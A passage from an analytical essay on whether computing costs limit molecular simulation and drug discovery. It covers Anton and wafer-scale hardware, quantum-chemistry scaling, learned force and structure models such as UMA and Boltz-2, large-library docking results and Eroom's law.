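Some important events take much longer. Drug molecules typically take between milliseconds and hours to leave their target proteins, according to Rossetti and Mandelli. Simulating one hour in steps of 2 femtoseconds takes 1.8 × 10^18 steps, or about 57,000 years at a million steps per second.

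Chemists therefore use enhanced sampling, a group of methods that push the simulated molecule out of positions where it would otherwise stay for a long time. These methods can give reliable average properties, but many of them distort the timing of events. Researchers also often have to choose in advance which motions to push along. Rossetti and Mandelli describe simulations in which the predicted rate of a drug leaving the protein p38 depended on that choice.

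### Anton

D. E. Shaw Research, a private company in New York, got around the speed limit by designing its own computers. Shaw and colleagues reported in *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* (2009) that the first, Anton, could simulate about a millisecond of protein motion, roughly a hundred times longer than earlier simulations.

Anton's chips contain circuits that calculate the force between a pair of atoms directly, without a general-purpose program. Each Anton 3 chip has 528 groups of these circuits, along with special circuits for bonds and ordinary programmable cores for the rest. Connections between chips improve more slowly than the chips themselves, according to *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3* (2022), so Anton 3 also needs a special network that compresses data and sends it directly between neighbouring chips.

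| Machine | Processors | System | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 1 | Protein in water, 24,000 atoms | 4,700 |
| First Anton | 512 | Protein in water, 24,000 atoms | 87,500 |
| Anton 2 | 512 | Protein in water, 24,000 atoms | 404,000 |
| Anton 3 | 64 | Protein in water, 24,000 atoms | 980,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-2 | 1 wafer | Tantalum, 200,000 atoms | 1,144,000 |

The first row is converted from Exxact's result, and the others come from Perez and colleagues. At 980,000 steps per second and 2 femtoseconds a step, Anton 3 covers a millisecond in about six days. With 512 chips, it simulates a million atoms at 100 microseconds a day (Shaw and Moraes, 2021, *Anton 3*). A B200 would take more than two years to do what that machine does in a day.

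But custom chips only partly overcome the timescale limit. Perez and colleagues date the first Anton's result to 2007 and Anton 3's to 2021. Over those 14 years, the number of transistors per chip grew 159-fold, but the simulation speed for a small protein grew only 11-fold, or 19% a year.

Anton uses relatively little energy. The chips in a 512-chip Anton 3 draw about 184 kilowatts, or 44 kilowatt-hours per simulated microsecond for a million atoms, compared with about 210 kilowatt-hours on a B200 for a similar system. Development costs more than energy. Middleton and Cordiner put the cost of designing a custom chip in the millions of dollars, which is probably too low for Anton 3. Its chips use a 7 nm process, and even at 14 nm a set of masks alone could cost $10 million to $18 million.

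Few researchers can use an Anton. Madrid (2024) announced that an Anton 3 would soon arrive at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, where biomedical researchers could use it free for non-commercial work. Perez and colleagues consider the design rigid because its circuits suit only one class of force fields. Researchers who study metals or want to try a new kind of force calculation gain little from it.

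### Molecular dynamics on a wafer

The American company Cerebras makes a processor from almost an entire silicon wafer, mainly for AI. Its second version, the WSE-2, has 850,000 cores, each with its own memory and able to send a message to a neighbouring core in one clock cycle. According to Middleton and Cordiner, a single transfer between the main processor and a GPU on an ordinary machine takes several microseconds. The fastest simulation on the wafer completes an entire step in 0.87 microseconds.

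*Breaking the Molecular Dynamics Timescale Barrier Using a Wafer-Scale System* (2024) describes a simulation that gave every atom its own core on a wafer-scale chip and ran 179 times as fast as on Frontier, an American supercomputer with tens of thousands of GPUs. Later the same year, LLNL's *NNSA researchers break the molecular-dynamics timescale barrier with world’s largest chip* reported 699,000 steps per second for 800,000 atoms of the metal tantalum, 457 times as fast as Frontier. Perez and colleagues then used four cores per atom for a smaller piece of tantalum and reached 1.144 million steps per second, or about 100 microseconds of simulated time a day. A fifth core per atom made the simulation slower. Frontier can simulate trillions of atoms, but it covers less than 0.3 microseconds a day however few atoms it simulates.

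These results don't yet help drug designers. The tantalum simulations include no long-range electrical forces, and each atom interacts with only 14 others. Simulations of tungsten, in which each atom interacts with 59 others, ran at less than half the speed. The WSE-2 also has no 64-bit circuits. In November 2024 Perez and colleagues were still extending the method to other materials, and thought the wafer's fast connections would also suit proteins.

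Cerebras (2024) claimed that its wafer system was 20% faster than Anton 3 while using 7% of the power. The power figure is based on an Anton 3 with 512 processors drawing 400 kilowatts, but Perez and colleagues list Anton 3's record as the work of 64 processors. An eighth of the processors would draw about 50 kilowatts, so the wafer system's 28 kilowatts is more than half the power of the machine that set the record. The speeds aren't directly comparable either, because simulating a protein involves calculating more complicated forces, and each step can usually cover more time.

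AI customers pay for the development of wafer processors, which is an advantage over Anton, but they also get priority on the supply. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to a deal worth over $10 billion for Cerebras systems to run its models. The newer WSE-3 has only 6% more cores than the WSE-2, so at one atom per core it can't simulate many more atoms.

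### Forces that more computing won't correct

A longer simulation reduces the error from sampling too few positions, but not the error in the force field. If b is the force field's error, s the sampling error of one run and n the number of independent runs, then the typical total error is

√(b² + s²/n)

Suppose the systematic error b and the random error s of a single run are both 1 kilocalorie per mole. One run then has a total error of 1.41 kilocalories per mole, and the average of a hundred runs has an error of 1.005. The hundred runs cost a hundred times as much but remove less than a third of the error. An error of 1 kilocalorie per mole changes a drug's predicted binding strength about fivefold.

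Middleton and Cordiner point out that force fields often fail for molecules unlike the ones used to tune them. An ordinary force field gives each atom a fixed charge and each molecule a fixed set of bonds. It therefore can't describe a drug that forms a chemical bond with its target, and it often does badly when a metal atom holds the drug in place or when nearby charges shift the electrons.

The usual remedy is to model the electrons in the important region with quantum mechanics and use a force field for everything else. Rossetti and Mandelli report speeds for this method with about 150 atoms in the quantum region. One program simulated 1.83 picoseconds a day on two GPUs, while another simulated 0.74 on 1,764 nodes (separate computers) without GPUs. GPUs clearly help a great deal, although the programs simulated different proteins and represented the electrons differently.

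The method still costs far more than ordinary molecular dynamics. At H100 rental prices, a simulation that covers 1.83 picoseconds a day on two GPUs costs about $100 per picosecond, or $100 million per microsecond. Chemists can therefore use the method to examine one stage of a reaction, but not to simulate a drug binding to its target. Cheaper learned models that approximate quantum calculations may eventually make these longer simulations possible.

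### How quantum calculations grow

The most common quantum method is density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a molecule's energy from the density of its electrons at each point in space. In DFT's usual form, the amount of computation grows roughly with the cube of the molecule's size. This is because the program solves equations involving large matrices, and doubling the number of rows and columns in a matrix requires about eight times as much computation.

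CCSD(T), a more accurate method that chemists often use as a reference, accounts for how electrons avoid one another, including in groups of three. The step that takes the most computing covers every combination of three occupied and four empty orbitals (the regions in which electrons can be found), so the work grows with the seventh power of the system's size. The table shows how much larger a system each method can handle with more computing. The force-field row starts from 100,000 atoms.

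| Method | Growth of work | With 8 times the computing | With 1,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force field | N log N | 6.9 times larger | 640 times larger |
| DFT | N³ | 2 times larger | 10 times larger |
| CCSD(T) | N⁷ | 1.35 times larger | 2.7 times larger |

If 64-bit computing per dollar keeps growing by about 22% a year, the largest molecule a chemist can model on a fixed budget will double in size in about 10 years with DFT and about 24 years with CCSD(T). These figures are for a single arrangement of the atoms. Larger molecules usually also have slower motions, so simulating them takes more steps.

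Better algorithms can speed up molecular simulation more than better chips can. In many materials, an electron is affected mainly by its surroundings, so programs can ignore distant effects, and the work then grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. *Stable and Efficient Linear Scaling First-Principles Molecular Dynamics for 10,000+ atoms* (2014) simulated 32,768 silicon atoms this way, at 18 minutes per step on 1,024 processors. *Towards Electronic Structure-Based Ab-Initio Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2021) used a more approximate method to complete one step for more than 100 million atoms in under an hour. But at an hour per step, simulating even one picosecond would take about three weeks, so these methods increase the size of a simulation far more than the time it covers.

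### The cost per compound

Drug designers often want to know whether a small change to a molecule would make it bind more strongly. They don't have to simulate the molecule binding, which could take far too long. Instead, the program gradually turns compound A into compound B, once inside the protein and once in water. Its energy function mixes the two:

U(λ) = (1 − λ) × U_A + λ × U_B

As λ goes from 0 to 1, A becomes B. The free energy of the change is the average slope of U, added up over the whole path:

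ΔG = ∫ ⟨∂U/∂λ⟩ dλ

The difference in binding free energy between B and A is ΔG in the protein minus ΔG in water. The intermediate molecules can't exist, but this doesn't matter because the free energy difference depends only on the start and end states.

Published speeds allow a rough estimate of the price. Suppose a laboratory uses 12 values of λ, simulates each for 5 nanoseconds, and runs everything three times, for a total of 180 nanoseconds in the protein. At half the speed the H100 reaches on the 80,000-atom membrane protein, this takes about 22 hours and costs $85. The simulations in water are much smaller and might add $15, bringing the total to about $100 per compound on rented chips, or less than €5 for the use of an L40S that the laboratory owns. A single run would cost about $35 on rented chips, and a difficult compound that needs four times as much sampling would cost $400.

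These calculations suit cheap hardware because the simulations for each compound and each value of λ can run on separate chips. At $100 per compound, 100 H100s would screen 300 compounds in just over three days. This is consistent with *Pre-Exascale Computing of Protein–Ligand Binding Free Energies*, which reports screening hundreds of compounds within days on a large supercomputer.

At $100 per compound, testing 10,000 compounds would cost about $1 million. Rossetti and Mandelli describe a study by Google Research and the drug company Relay Therapeutics that looked for a cheaper way to search 10,000 related compounds for those that bind best to a protein called TYK2. The researchers calculated binding free energies for only 6% of the compounds and used a statistical model to predict the rest. This method found 75 of the 100 best compounds, and its 600 calculations would cost $60,000 at the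 same price.

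## Learned models in place of molecular simulation

A chemist who has calculated the energies of many molecules can train a neural network on the results and use it to predict the energies of others. The original calculations take a lot of computing time, but each prediction takes a fraction of a second. Other networks learn from laboratory measurements and predict a protein's shape, or how strongly a drug attaches to it. Like language models, these networks spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, so they can use circuits in AI chips that ordinary simulation programs leave idle.

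### When a learned model pays for itself

The developer of a learned model pays a large cost once, and after that each use is cheap. The number of uses needed to recover the first cost is

N = F ÷ (c₁ − c₂)

where F is the cost of the data and training, c₁ the cost of the original calculation, and c₂ the cost of one prediction.

For example, *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset released by Meta that gives energies and forces for more than 140 million arrangements of up to 350 atoms. Calculating these with DFT, the most common quantum method, took 6.6 billion core-hours (hours of work by one processor core), or about 45 per calculation. If a core-hour costs 1 cent, a rough assumption, the dataset cost $66 million and each calculation 45 cents.

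Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, trained a family of models on OMol25 and four other datasets. Training UMA-S, the smallest, took about 46,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips, worth $184,000 at $4 an hour. On a rented H100, UMA-S calculates the forces on 100 atoms 44 times a second, at about 0.0025 cents each time. Counting only the OMol25 data,

N = ($66,000,000 + $184,000) ÷ $0.45 ≈ 147 million

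One H100 would make that many predictions in 39 days. The assumed price of a core-hour hardly affects the break-even point, because it changes the cost of the data and the saving per use by the same factor. When data make up nearly all of the cost, a model breaks even after about as many uses as there are calculations in its training set. A laboratory that trained a small model on 10,000 calculations of its own would break even after a little over 10,000 uses.

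These savings are partly hypothetical. At one femtosecond a step, 147 million steps cover only 0.15 microseconds, and no chemist would have paid $66 million to simulate that with DFT. Without the model, nobody would have done most of the work it is used for. Meta gives the data and models away, so users pay none of the initial cost. It ran nearly all the calculations on otherwise idle servers.

Failed predictions raise the break-even number, N. If half the results are unusable and a chemist must redo them with DFT, the saving per use falls by half and N doubles. *UniFFBench* (2025) compared learned force models with experimental measurements. The models' time per simulation step differed only fourfold, but their practical efficiency differed 53-fold once the comparison included simulations that failed to finish.

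### Learned force models

A learned force model takes the elements and positions of the atoms, and the system's total charge and spin, and returns the system's energy and the force on each atom. A molecular dynamics program can use these forces instead of a force field's. UMA repeatedly updates its description of each atom using information from neighbouring atoms within 0.6 nanometres. The computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of atoms, much more slowly than in DFT.

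UMA-S simulates 1,000 atoms at 16 steps a second on an H100, or 1.4 nanoseconds a day. At the $3.92 hourly rent used for the earlier simulations, a picosecond costs about 7 cents. The mixed quantum method from the previous section costs about $100 per picosecond, with only about 150 atoms in its quantum region. The newer UMA-S-1.2 reaches 24 steps a second.

Ordinary force fields are still much faster than learned models. The learned model UMA-S would simulate between 9 and 17 picoseconds a day for a system of 50,000 to 100,000 atoms, while GROMACS simulates 400 nanoseconds a day for an 80,000-atom protein system on the same type of chip. Learned models can reduce errors in the forces, but long simulations of large systems take much more computing time with them.

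The table gives the average difference from DFT, in kilocalories per mole, as measured by Levine and colleagues. Chemists often treat an error of 1 as accurate enough. UMA-M is larger than UMA-S, but the two versions shown were also trained on different releases of the data.

| Energy difference | UMA-S-1.2 | UMA-M-1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Between shapes of the same molecule | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Strain in a drug molecule | 0.10 | 0.07 |
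| Between a drug and its binding site | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| Between molecules over 0.6 nm apart | 0.74 | 3.18 |
| After adding or removing an electron | 4.08 | 3.15 |
| After changing the electrons' spin | 5.69 | 7.73 |

The models do very well on ordinary organic molecules and badly when charge or spin changes, especially in molecules that contain metals. They can also miss interactions between distant molecules. For example, a model with a cutoff of 0.6 nanometres computes no interaction between two molecules that are 0.7 nanometres apart with nothing between them. UMA-S-1.2 greatly reduced this error after changes to both its design and its training data. All of these tests compare the models with DFT, so a model that scored perfectly would still reproduce DFT's errors.

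If a learned model predicts forces separately from energy, the simulated atoms may also gain or lose energy in violation of the laws of physics. UMA-S and UMA-M avoid this by calculating forces from the slope of the predicted energy, which takes more computation.

Learned models let chemists benefit from some, but not all, of the progress in AI chips. Wood and colleagues trained the first UMA models mostly with 16-bit numbers, which alone would have reduced accuracy by 20 to 50%. A short final phase of 32-bit training recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. They trained UMA-S-1.2 with 32-bit numbers throughout. The 4-bit circuits that account for much of the recent growth in AI computing per dollar are therefore of little use for this work.

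### Structure predictors

AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its second version led to a Nobel Prize in 2024. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Similar open models include Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Boltz-2. Biohub's *AI models* describes a newer one, ESMFold2, and an atlas of 6.8 billion proteins.

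These models were trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank, which holds over 200,000 experimentally determined structures, according to *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025). They therefore mostly save laboratory work, and they also give simulations a starting structure when no experimental one exists.

The network stores information about every pair of units in the system, where a unit is usually one amino acid or one atom of a drug. It updates each pair using every possible third unit, so the computation for these updates grows with the cube of the number of units. *TerraBind* (2026) describes a model that first finds the binding site and then repeats the calculation on only 196 units around it. For a system of 784 units, that would reduce the computation for the updates in the second calculation by a factor of 64.

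Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) tested Boltz-2 and other models on structures from 2024 and 2025 that differed substantially from the training data. Boltz-2 was as accurate as Boltz-1 or slightly better, and slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3. They say it did not improve more mainly because its design was similar and its structural training data had barely changed. It improved most on RNA and on DNA-protein complexes, for which they had added many confident Boltz-1 predictions to the training data.

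Structure predictors sometimes place atoms so close together that they overlap, or produce the mirror image of the correct molecule. Boltz-2x, a version of Boltz-2, reduces these errors by applying simple physical rules as it generates a structure. *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in Boltz-2. For 28 of its 100 top-ranked compounds against one protein and 30 of 100 against another, the predicted positions implied the wrong number of hydrogen atoms. For example, a flexible ring came out flat, like a different chemical group. Boltz-2 doesn't place hydrogens itself, so the error appeared only when other software added them. A simulation that started from such a structure would model the wrong molecule.

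Boltz-2's confidence scores gave little warning of mistakes. Wan and colleagues tested 38,482 compounds, and all scored above 0.8 out of 1. Yet for the main protease of the COVID-19 virus, Boltz-2 placed about 11% of the compounds far from the known binding site. Some may really bind elsewhere, but probably not that many.

Proteins also move, and a single predicted structure can't show how. Boltz-2 often misses large changes of shape that happen when a drug binds. BioEmu generates many shapes that a protein is likely to adopt, without simulating the path between them. Passaro and colleagues, who developed Boltz-2, compared both models with molecular dynamics simulations. BioEmu better matched the variety of shapes in the simulations, while Boltz-2 better predicted how much each part of a protein moves. The comparison didn't test either model against real proteins. BioEmu's shapes also have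 no order in time, so they don't directly show how long a change takes.

### Boltz-2 and binding strength

Boltz-2 also predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. It takes the protein's sequence and the molecule's chemical formula, predicts their combined structure, and estimates the probability and strength of binding. Its developers trained this part on about 1.2 million measured binding strengths and on screening results that recorded only whether a compound was active.

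Passaro and colleagues report that Boltz-2 approaches the accuracy of free energy calculations while running more than 1,000 times faster. Wan and colleagues' tests support the claim about speed. Each prediction took 74 to 77 seconds on one GH200 chip, which would cost about 8 cents at the H100 rent of $3.92 an hour, compared with the previous section's estimate of $100 for a free energy calculation. Screening a library of 460,000 compounds would cost about $39,000 with Boltz-2 and $46 million with free energy calculations. Even with Boltz-2, screening all 76 billion molecules in the supplier Enamine's catalogue of compounds it could make would cost over $6 billion. Passaro and colleagues instead trained a second model to propose promising molecules from that catalogue, so they needed only 117,000 Boltz-2 predictions.

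Boltz-2's accuracy depends on the protein. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 if predictions and measurements lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Boltz-2 reached 0.66 on four well-studied proteins. *Deep Learning for Protein-Ligand Binding*, a blog article, gives 0.78 on the same proteins for FEP+, a leading commercial free energy program. On eight private datasets from Recursion, a drug company that helped develop Boltz-2, the model's r exceeded 0.55 for three, and its performance on the other five was limited.

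Finding a few active compounds in a large library is easier than ranking similar compounds. In the developers' screening tests, the top 0.5% of Boltz-2's ranking contained 18.4 times as many active compounds as a random selection of the same size. If 500 of 100,000 compounds were active, a laboratory that tested the top 500 would find about 46 of them, compared with two or three in a random 500.

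### Independent tests of Boltz-2

Wan and colleagues compared Boltz-2 with their own method, ESMACS, which averages many short simulations of each compound. They used two proteins, the viral protease and the cancer drug target TNKS2, and also compared both methods with measurements. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* tested Boltz-2 on kinases, a large family of enzymes that many cancer drugs block. *ToolMol* (2026) compared Boltz-2 with free energy calculations on 32 compounds with known activity against one kinase, c-MET.

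| Test | Standard of comparison | r for Boltz-2 | r for another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinases | Measurements | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.53 (each drug's average) |
| TNKS2, 1,137 compounds | Measurements | 0.77 | 0.23 (ESMACS) |
| c-MET, 32 compounds | Free energy calculations | 0.65 | 0.30 (docking) |
| TNKS2, 21,702 compounds | ESMACS | 0.45 | – |
| Viral protease, 16,780 compounds | ESMACS | 0.24 | – |

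Docking, the other method in the c-MET test, quickly fits a molecule into the binding site and scores the fit.

Wan and colleagues conclude that Boltz-2 isn't precise enough to identify promising drug candidates. Its weak agreement with ESMACS is poor evidence for this, because ESMACS agreed much less well with the TNKS2 measurements than Boltz-2 did. But Boltz-2's score of 0.77 is probably too high, since its training data included measurements from before June 2023. Many of the compounds in the two large sets came from a program that designed them to score well in ESMACS. Without laboratory measurements of those compounds, nobody can tell which method ranked them better.

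A stronger argument for their conclusion is that Boltz-2 can't reliably rank its best candidates. Its estimates for the top 100 compounds lay within 1 kilocalorie per mole of one another, while two runs on the same compound could differ by about 1.5. Its estimates also span too narrow a range. In the kinase test, it usually underestimated how strongly the strong binders bind and overestimated the weak ones.

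Other tests raise doubts about what Boltz-2 has learned. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reviews a test on ten varied proteins in which Boltz-2 barely outperformed commercial docking programs and took longer. In another test, it ranked a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder about 75% of the time, compared with 58 to 65% for docking. But its estimates hardly changed when the molecule was moved within the binding site, or when the site was mutated in ways that should have affected binding. This suggests that it relies heavily on similarity to compounds and proteins in its training data.

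*STORM* (2026) describes a model that doesn't use three-dimensional structures, yet performs about as well as Boltz-2 on three of the benchmarks that Boltz-2's developers used. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) compared Boltz-2 with a model that takes only the drug molecule as input. Their predictions agreed for only one of four proteins, the one for which the Protein Data Bank contains compounds similar to those in the test.

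However, Boltz-2 has probably learned more than a list of known binders. The antiviral review cites an analysis by Chen, who found an error in Boltz-2's training data that its predictions did not repeat, and argued that it must have learned some physics. Boltz-2 also did much better on kinases than a simple model based on each drug's average strength. But its estimates are much less trustworthy for unfamiliar proteins. They are also less reliable when water molecules or metal ions help hold the drug in place, because the part of the model that predicts binding strength doesn't explicitly include them.

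### Training compute compared with language models

Scientific models need far less computing to train than leading language models. Wood and colleagues put their training budget at around 10^22 operations. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, has up to 40 billion parameters (adjustable weights), according to NVIDIA. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* reports that it was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. At the usual rate of about six operations per parameter per token, training a model of that size would take about 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

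| Model | Training operations | Share of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| UMA | about 10^22 | 1/50,000 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 1/1,600 |
| Evo 2 | about 2.2 × 10^24 | 1/230 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |

Evo 2, which its developers called the largest AI model for biology when they released it, used more compute than GPT-3. It learns patterns in genomes and doesn't replace molecular simulation. Epoch AI found that the largest protein language models, which also learn from sequences, used about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold. Villalobos and Atanasov, who collected data on more than 360 biological models for Epoch AI, found that these models grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and much more slowly afterwards.

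An operation can cost more in these models than in a language model because their calculations use the chips less efficiently. UMA-L, the most compute-intensive model in the family, took about 77,000 H100-hours for its first phase of training. If that phase used 10^22 operations, the chips ran at about 4% of their 16-bit peak speed. Even UMA-M, which took the most chip time, used only about $516,000 worth at $4 an hour, or roughly a thousandth of the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run.

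### Computing or measured data

A shortage of training data for learned force models is partly a shortage of computing, because each example has to be calculated. Wood and colleagues found that training for too long on the same examples made their models worse at new ones, and they suspect that the size of the dataset limits their largest models. At 1 cent per core-hour, generating the OMol25 data cost over 100 times as much as training UMA-M. Cheaper computing would therefore help, but much of the saving would have to come from processors suited to quantum chemistry, whose performance per dollar improves more slowly than that of AI chips.

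More calculations alone won't remove the remaining errors quickly. Levine and colleagues trained a small model on the first full release of OMol25 instead of a subset of 4 million calculations. This gave it roughly 25 times as much data, but its average energy error for unfamiliar chemical compositions fell only from 3.25 to 2.15 kilocalories per mole. Using a larger model reduced errors in spin energies by only about a quarter, so they expect to need better model designs too.

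Structure and binding predictors depend on measurements, and cheaper chips don't directly produce more of those. Boltz-2's 1.2 million binding measurements cover only about 2,000 groups of similar proteins. Many of the measurements come from laboratories that used different methods, which makes them hard to combine. Boltz-2 also used mostly the same experimental structures as Boltz-1 and predicts structure only slightly more accurately, which suggests that data matter more here than computing.

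Developers could calculate some of the missing binding data instead of measuring them. At $100 each, 1.2 million free energy calculations would cost $120 million, about a quarter of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. The results could cover proteins with few measurements, but a model trained on them would also learn the force field's errors. Laboratories would still have to measure enough of the same compounds to find those errors.

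## Whether computing costs hold back drug discovery

The fifth premise is that the cost of computing is what limits results. One way to test this for drug discovery is to imagine that all computing became free tomorrow, while everything else cost as much and took as long as before. If the premise were true, many more drugs would reach patients.

### What free computing would save

Drug researchers usually start from a target, most often a protein involved in a disease. They look for compounds that act on it, improve the best ones, and test them in cells and animals. A compound that passes these tests becomes a clinical candidate and goes into trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III checks this in many more patients. About 90% of candidates fail, according to Alacrita's *AI in Drug Discovery*, a consultancy paper that compiles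 others' estimates.

Alacrita estimates that 12 large companies spent an average of $2.284 billion on research and development per drug in 2022, and that developing a drug takes more than ten years. Discovery accounts for about a third of the cost and can last five to six years. Deloitte's survey of large companies gave a similar cost for 2024, $2.23 billion. These estimates depend heavily on the method. For 2010, Alacrita gives $1.188 billion, while Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, which draws on a different study, gives $2.17 billion.

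Computing is probably a small part of the cost of developing a drug. Free energy calculations for 10,000 compounds cost about $1 million at the prices in the section on simulation. Suppose companies spend five times that, or $5 million, on computing for every candidate that enters trials, including the computing for abandoned projects. With ten candidates per approved drug, that comes to $50 million, or about 2% of the total.

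Free computing wouldn't save much time either. *Neural networks vs bruteforce docking*, in The Medicine Maker, describes a search through 1.56 billion compounds that would have taken four months but took about ten days with a neural network. Removing all four months would shorten a ten-year development by about 3%. Trials would still have to treat patients for months or years to show whether the drug worked.

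Computing could matter far more if it helped companies choose better drug candidates. Raising the clinical success rate from 10% to 12% would cut the number of candidates needed for each approval from 10 to 8.3, on average. If costs fall in proportion, each approved drug would cost a sixth less, saving about $380 million, which is more than seven times the computing bill assumed above. Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, compared improvements in speed, cost and success rate at each stage, and also found that clinical success rates matter most.

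Small improvements at several stages multiply. Szalay calculates in an OECD essay that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step would halve the cost of a project. For example, if 60% of candidates pass phase I, 30% phase II and 55% phase III, about 10% pass all three. With a fifth fewer failures in each phase, the rates become 68%, 44% and 64%, and about 19% pass all three. Szalay adds that in the earliest stages, where each failure is cheap, companies save more by running fewer experiments.

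### Docking billions of compounds

The best evidence that more computing leads to better compounds comes from docking molecules in suppliers' make-to-order catalogues. Docking quickly scores how well a molecule fits a protein. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) puts these catalogues at close to 100 billion listed molecules, and at over 4 trillion including those that suppliers could make but have not listed individually. A laboratory can test only a few hundred, so researchers choose them largely by their docking scores.

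An early success was a search through 138 million molecules for compounds that act on the dopamine D4 receptor, a protein in the brain. The search took about 44,000 CPU-hours, or 1.2 days on 1,500 processor cores, according to *Ultra-large library docking for discovering new chemotypes*, a forum summary of the work. The review *G protein-coupled receptors* reports that 24% of the compounds tested were active. One worked at 180 picomolar, which is extremely potent for a compound straight from a search. Compounds with worse docking scores were active less often, so the scores helped predict activity.

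Comparisons between small and large libraries show more about the value of extra computing. Several have used AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that destroys antibiotics. In *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening*, Liu and colleagues (2025) docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC and tested 1,521. An earlier search had covered 99 million molecules and tested 44. The larger search had twice the hit rate and found stronger compounds.

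Mailhot and colleagues then moved to a library of 13.2 billion compounds. They report hit rates of 2%, 25% and 37% for the three libraries, a much larger jump between the first two than Liu and colleagues found. The two papers probably differ in how strong an inhibitor must be to count as a hit, and the 2% rate comes from a single hit among 44 compounds tested. Liu and colleagues found that hit rates stabilize only after several hundred tests.

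It is fairer to compare equal numbers of compounds. Mailhot and colleagues took 187 high-scoring compounds from each of the two larger libraries, which held 1.7 billion and 13.2 billion compounds. Of those from the 13.2 billion library, 27 blocked the enzyme AmpC at concentrations below 13 micromolar, compared with 11 from the 1.7 billion library. The strongest compound from the larger library worked at 220 nanomolar, and the strongest from the smaller one at 860 nanomolar. A library about eight times larger thus gave about two and a half times as many good hits, and its best compound was nearly four times as strong. AmpC is a favourable case, though, because the researchers know it unusually well.

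Results for the CB2 receptor, a possible target for pain and inflammation drugs, are less clear. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* (Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues, 2026) reports three searches. In the table, hits are compounds that bind at 15 micromolar or less. The hit counts in the last two rows are minimums because the researchers measured binding strength for only some of the compounds that looked active.

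| Library | Positions tried per molecule | Compounds tested | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 576,200 | 34 | 6 | 18% |
| 1.6 billion | 143,500 | 151 | 16 | 11% |
| 2.6 billion | 579,700 | 290 | 49 | 17% |

Contrary to the paper's abstract, the hit rate did not rise with the size of the library. However, the best compound from the largest library bound at least 14 times as strongly as the best from the smallest. This comparison is weak because the smallest search tested only 34 compounds and the largest used a different shape of the receptor.

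Chemists could also close that gap without a larger search. Rachman and colleagues made variants of two hits from the 7-million library, and the best variants bound 118 and 140 times as strongly as the original hits. Large libraries also helped with this step, because many of the variants could be ordered from them.

Computing did limit these searches. For the 1.6 billion molecules, Rachman and colleagues tried only a quarter as many positions per molecule, and the search still took 128,444 CPU-hours. But the cost was small by industry standards. At roughly 1 to 5 cents per CPU-hour, that search cost $1,300 to $6,400. Even if a supplier charged only $100 per compound, making the 151 compounds would cost $15,100. Searching the 2.6 billion molecules with four times as many positions would have taken about 840,000 CPU-hours and cost $8,000 to $42,000. That would be a noticeable expense for a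 university group but not for a large drug company.

Mailhot and colleagues say that docking a full library of 13.2 billion molecules is beyond academic resources. Their program, ChemSTEP, docks a random sample, searches the library for molecules similar to the best ones, docks those, and repeats. It found half of the top-scoring molecules after docking 0.03% of the library and 80% after docking 0.15%, which makes it roughly 500 to 1,500 times cheaper than docking everything. *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning guided docking screens* reports a saving of more than 1,000 times with a different method. Better chips alone would take about 17 years to reduce the cost by as much.

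Docking more compounds also brings diminishing returns. The best scores improve by about the same amount each time the library grows tenfold, so each further improvement takes ten times as much computation as the last. In the AmpC search, stopping ChemSTEP early raised the share of strong inhibitors among the compounds it had found. ChemSTEP usually found the 220-nanomolar compound by the time it had found half of the top-scoring compounds.

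### What drug companies are buying

Large drug companies are investing in their own computers. In October 2025 Eli Lilly announced a machine with 1,016 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and in January 2026 Lilly and Nvidia said they would spend up to $1 billion over five years on a joint laboratory, including staff and computing. The B300 is much better suited to machine-learning models than to quantum chemistry.

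These purchases show that Lilly expects computing to be useful, but they are poor evidence that the price of computing was holding the company back. At $100,000 per chip, including servers and networking, the machine would cost about $100 million, less than 1% of the roughly $11 billion Lilly spent on research and development in 2024. Lilly could have bought a smaller machine years earlier if it had expected more drugs to result.

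### Eroom's law

The drug industry's history gives reason to doubt that cheap computing will produce more drugs. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Scannell, Blanckley, Boldon and Warrington described this decline in 2012 and called it Eroom's law, after Moore's name spelled backwards. Over those 60 years, the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold.

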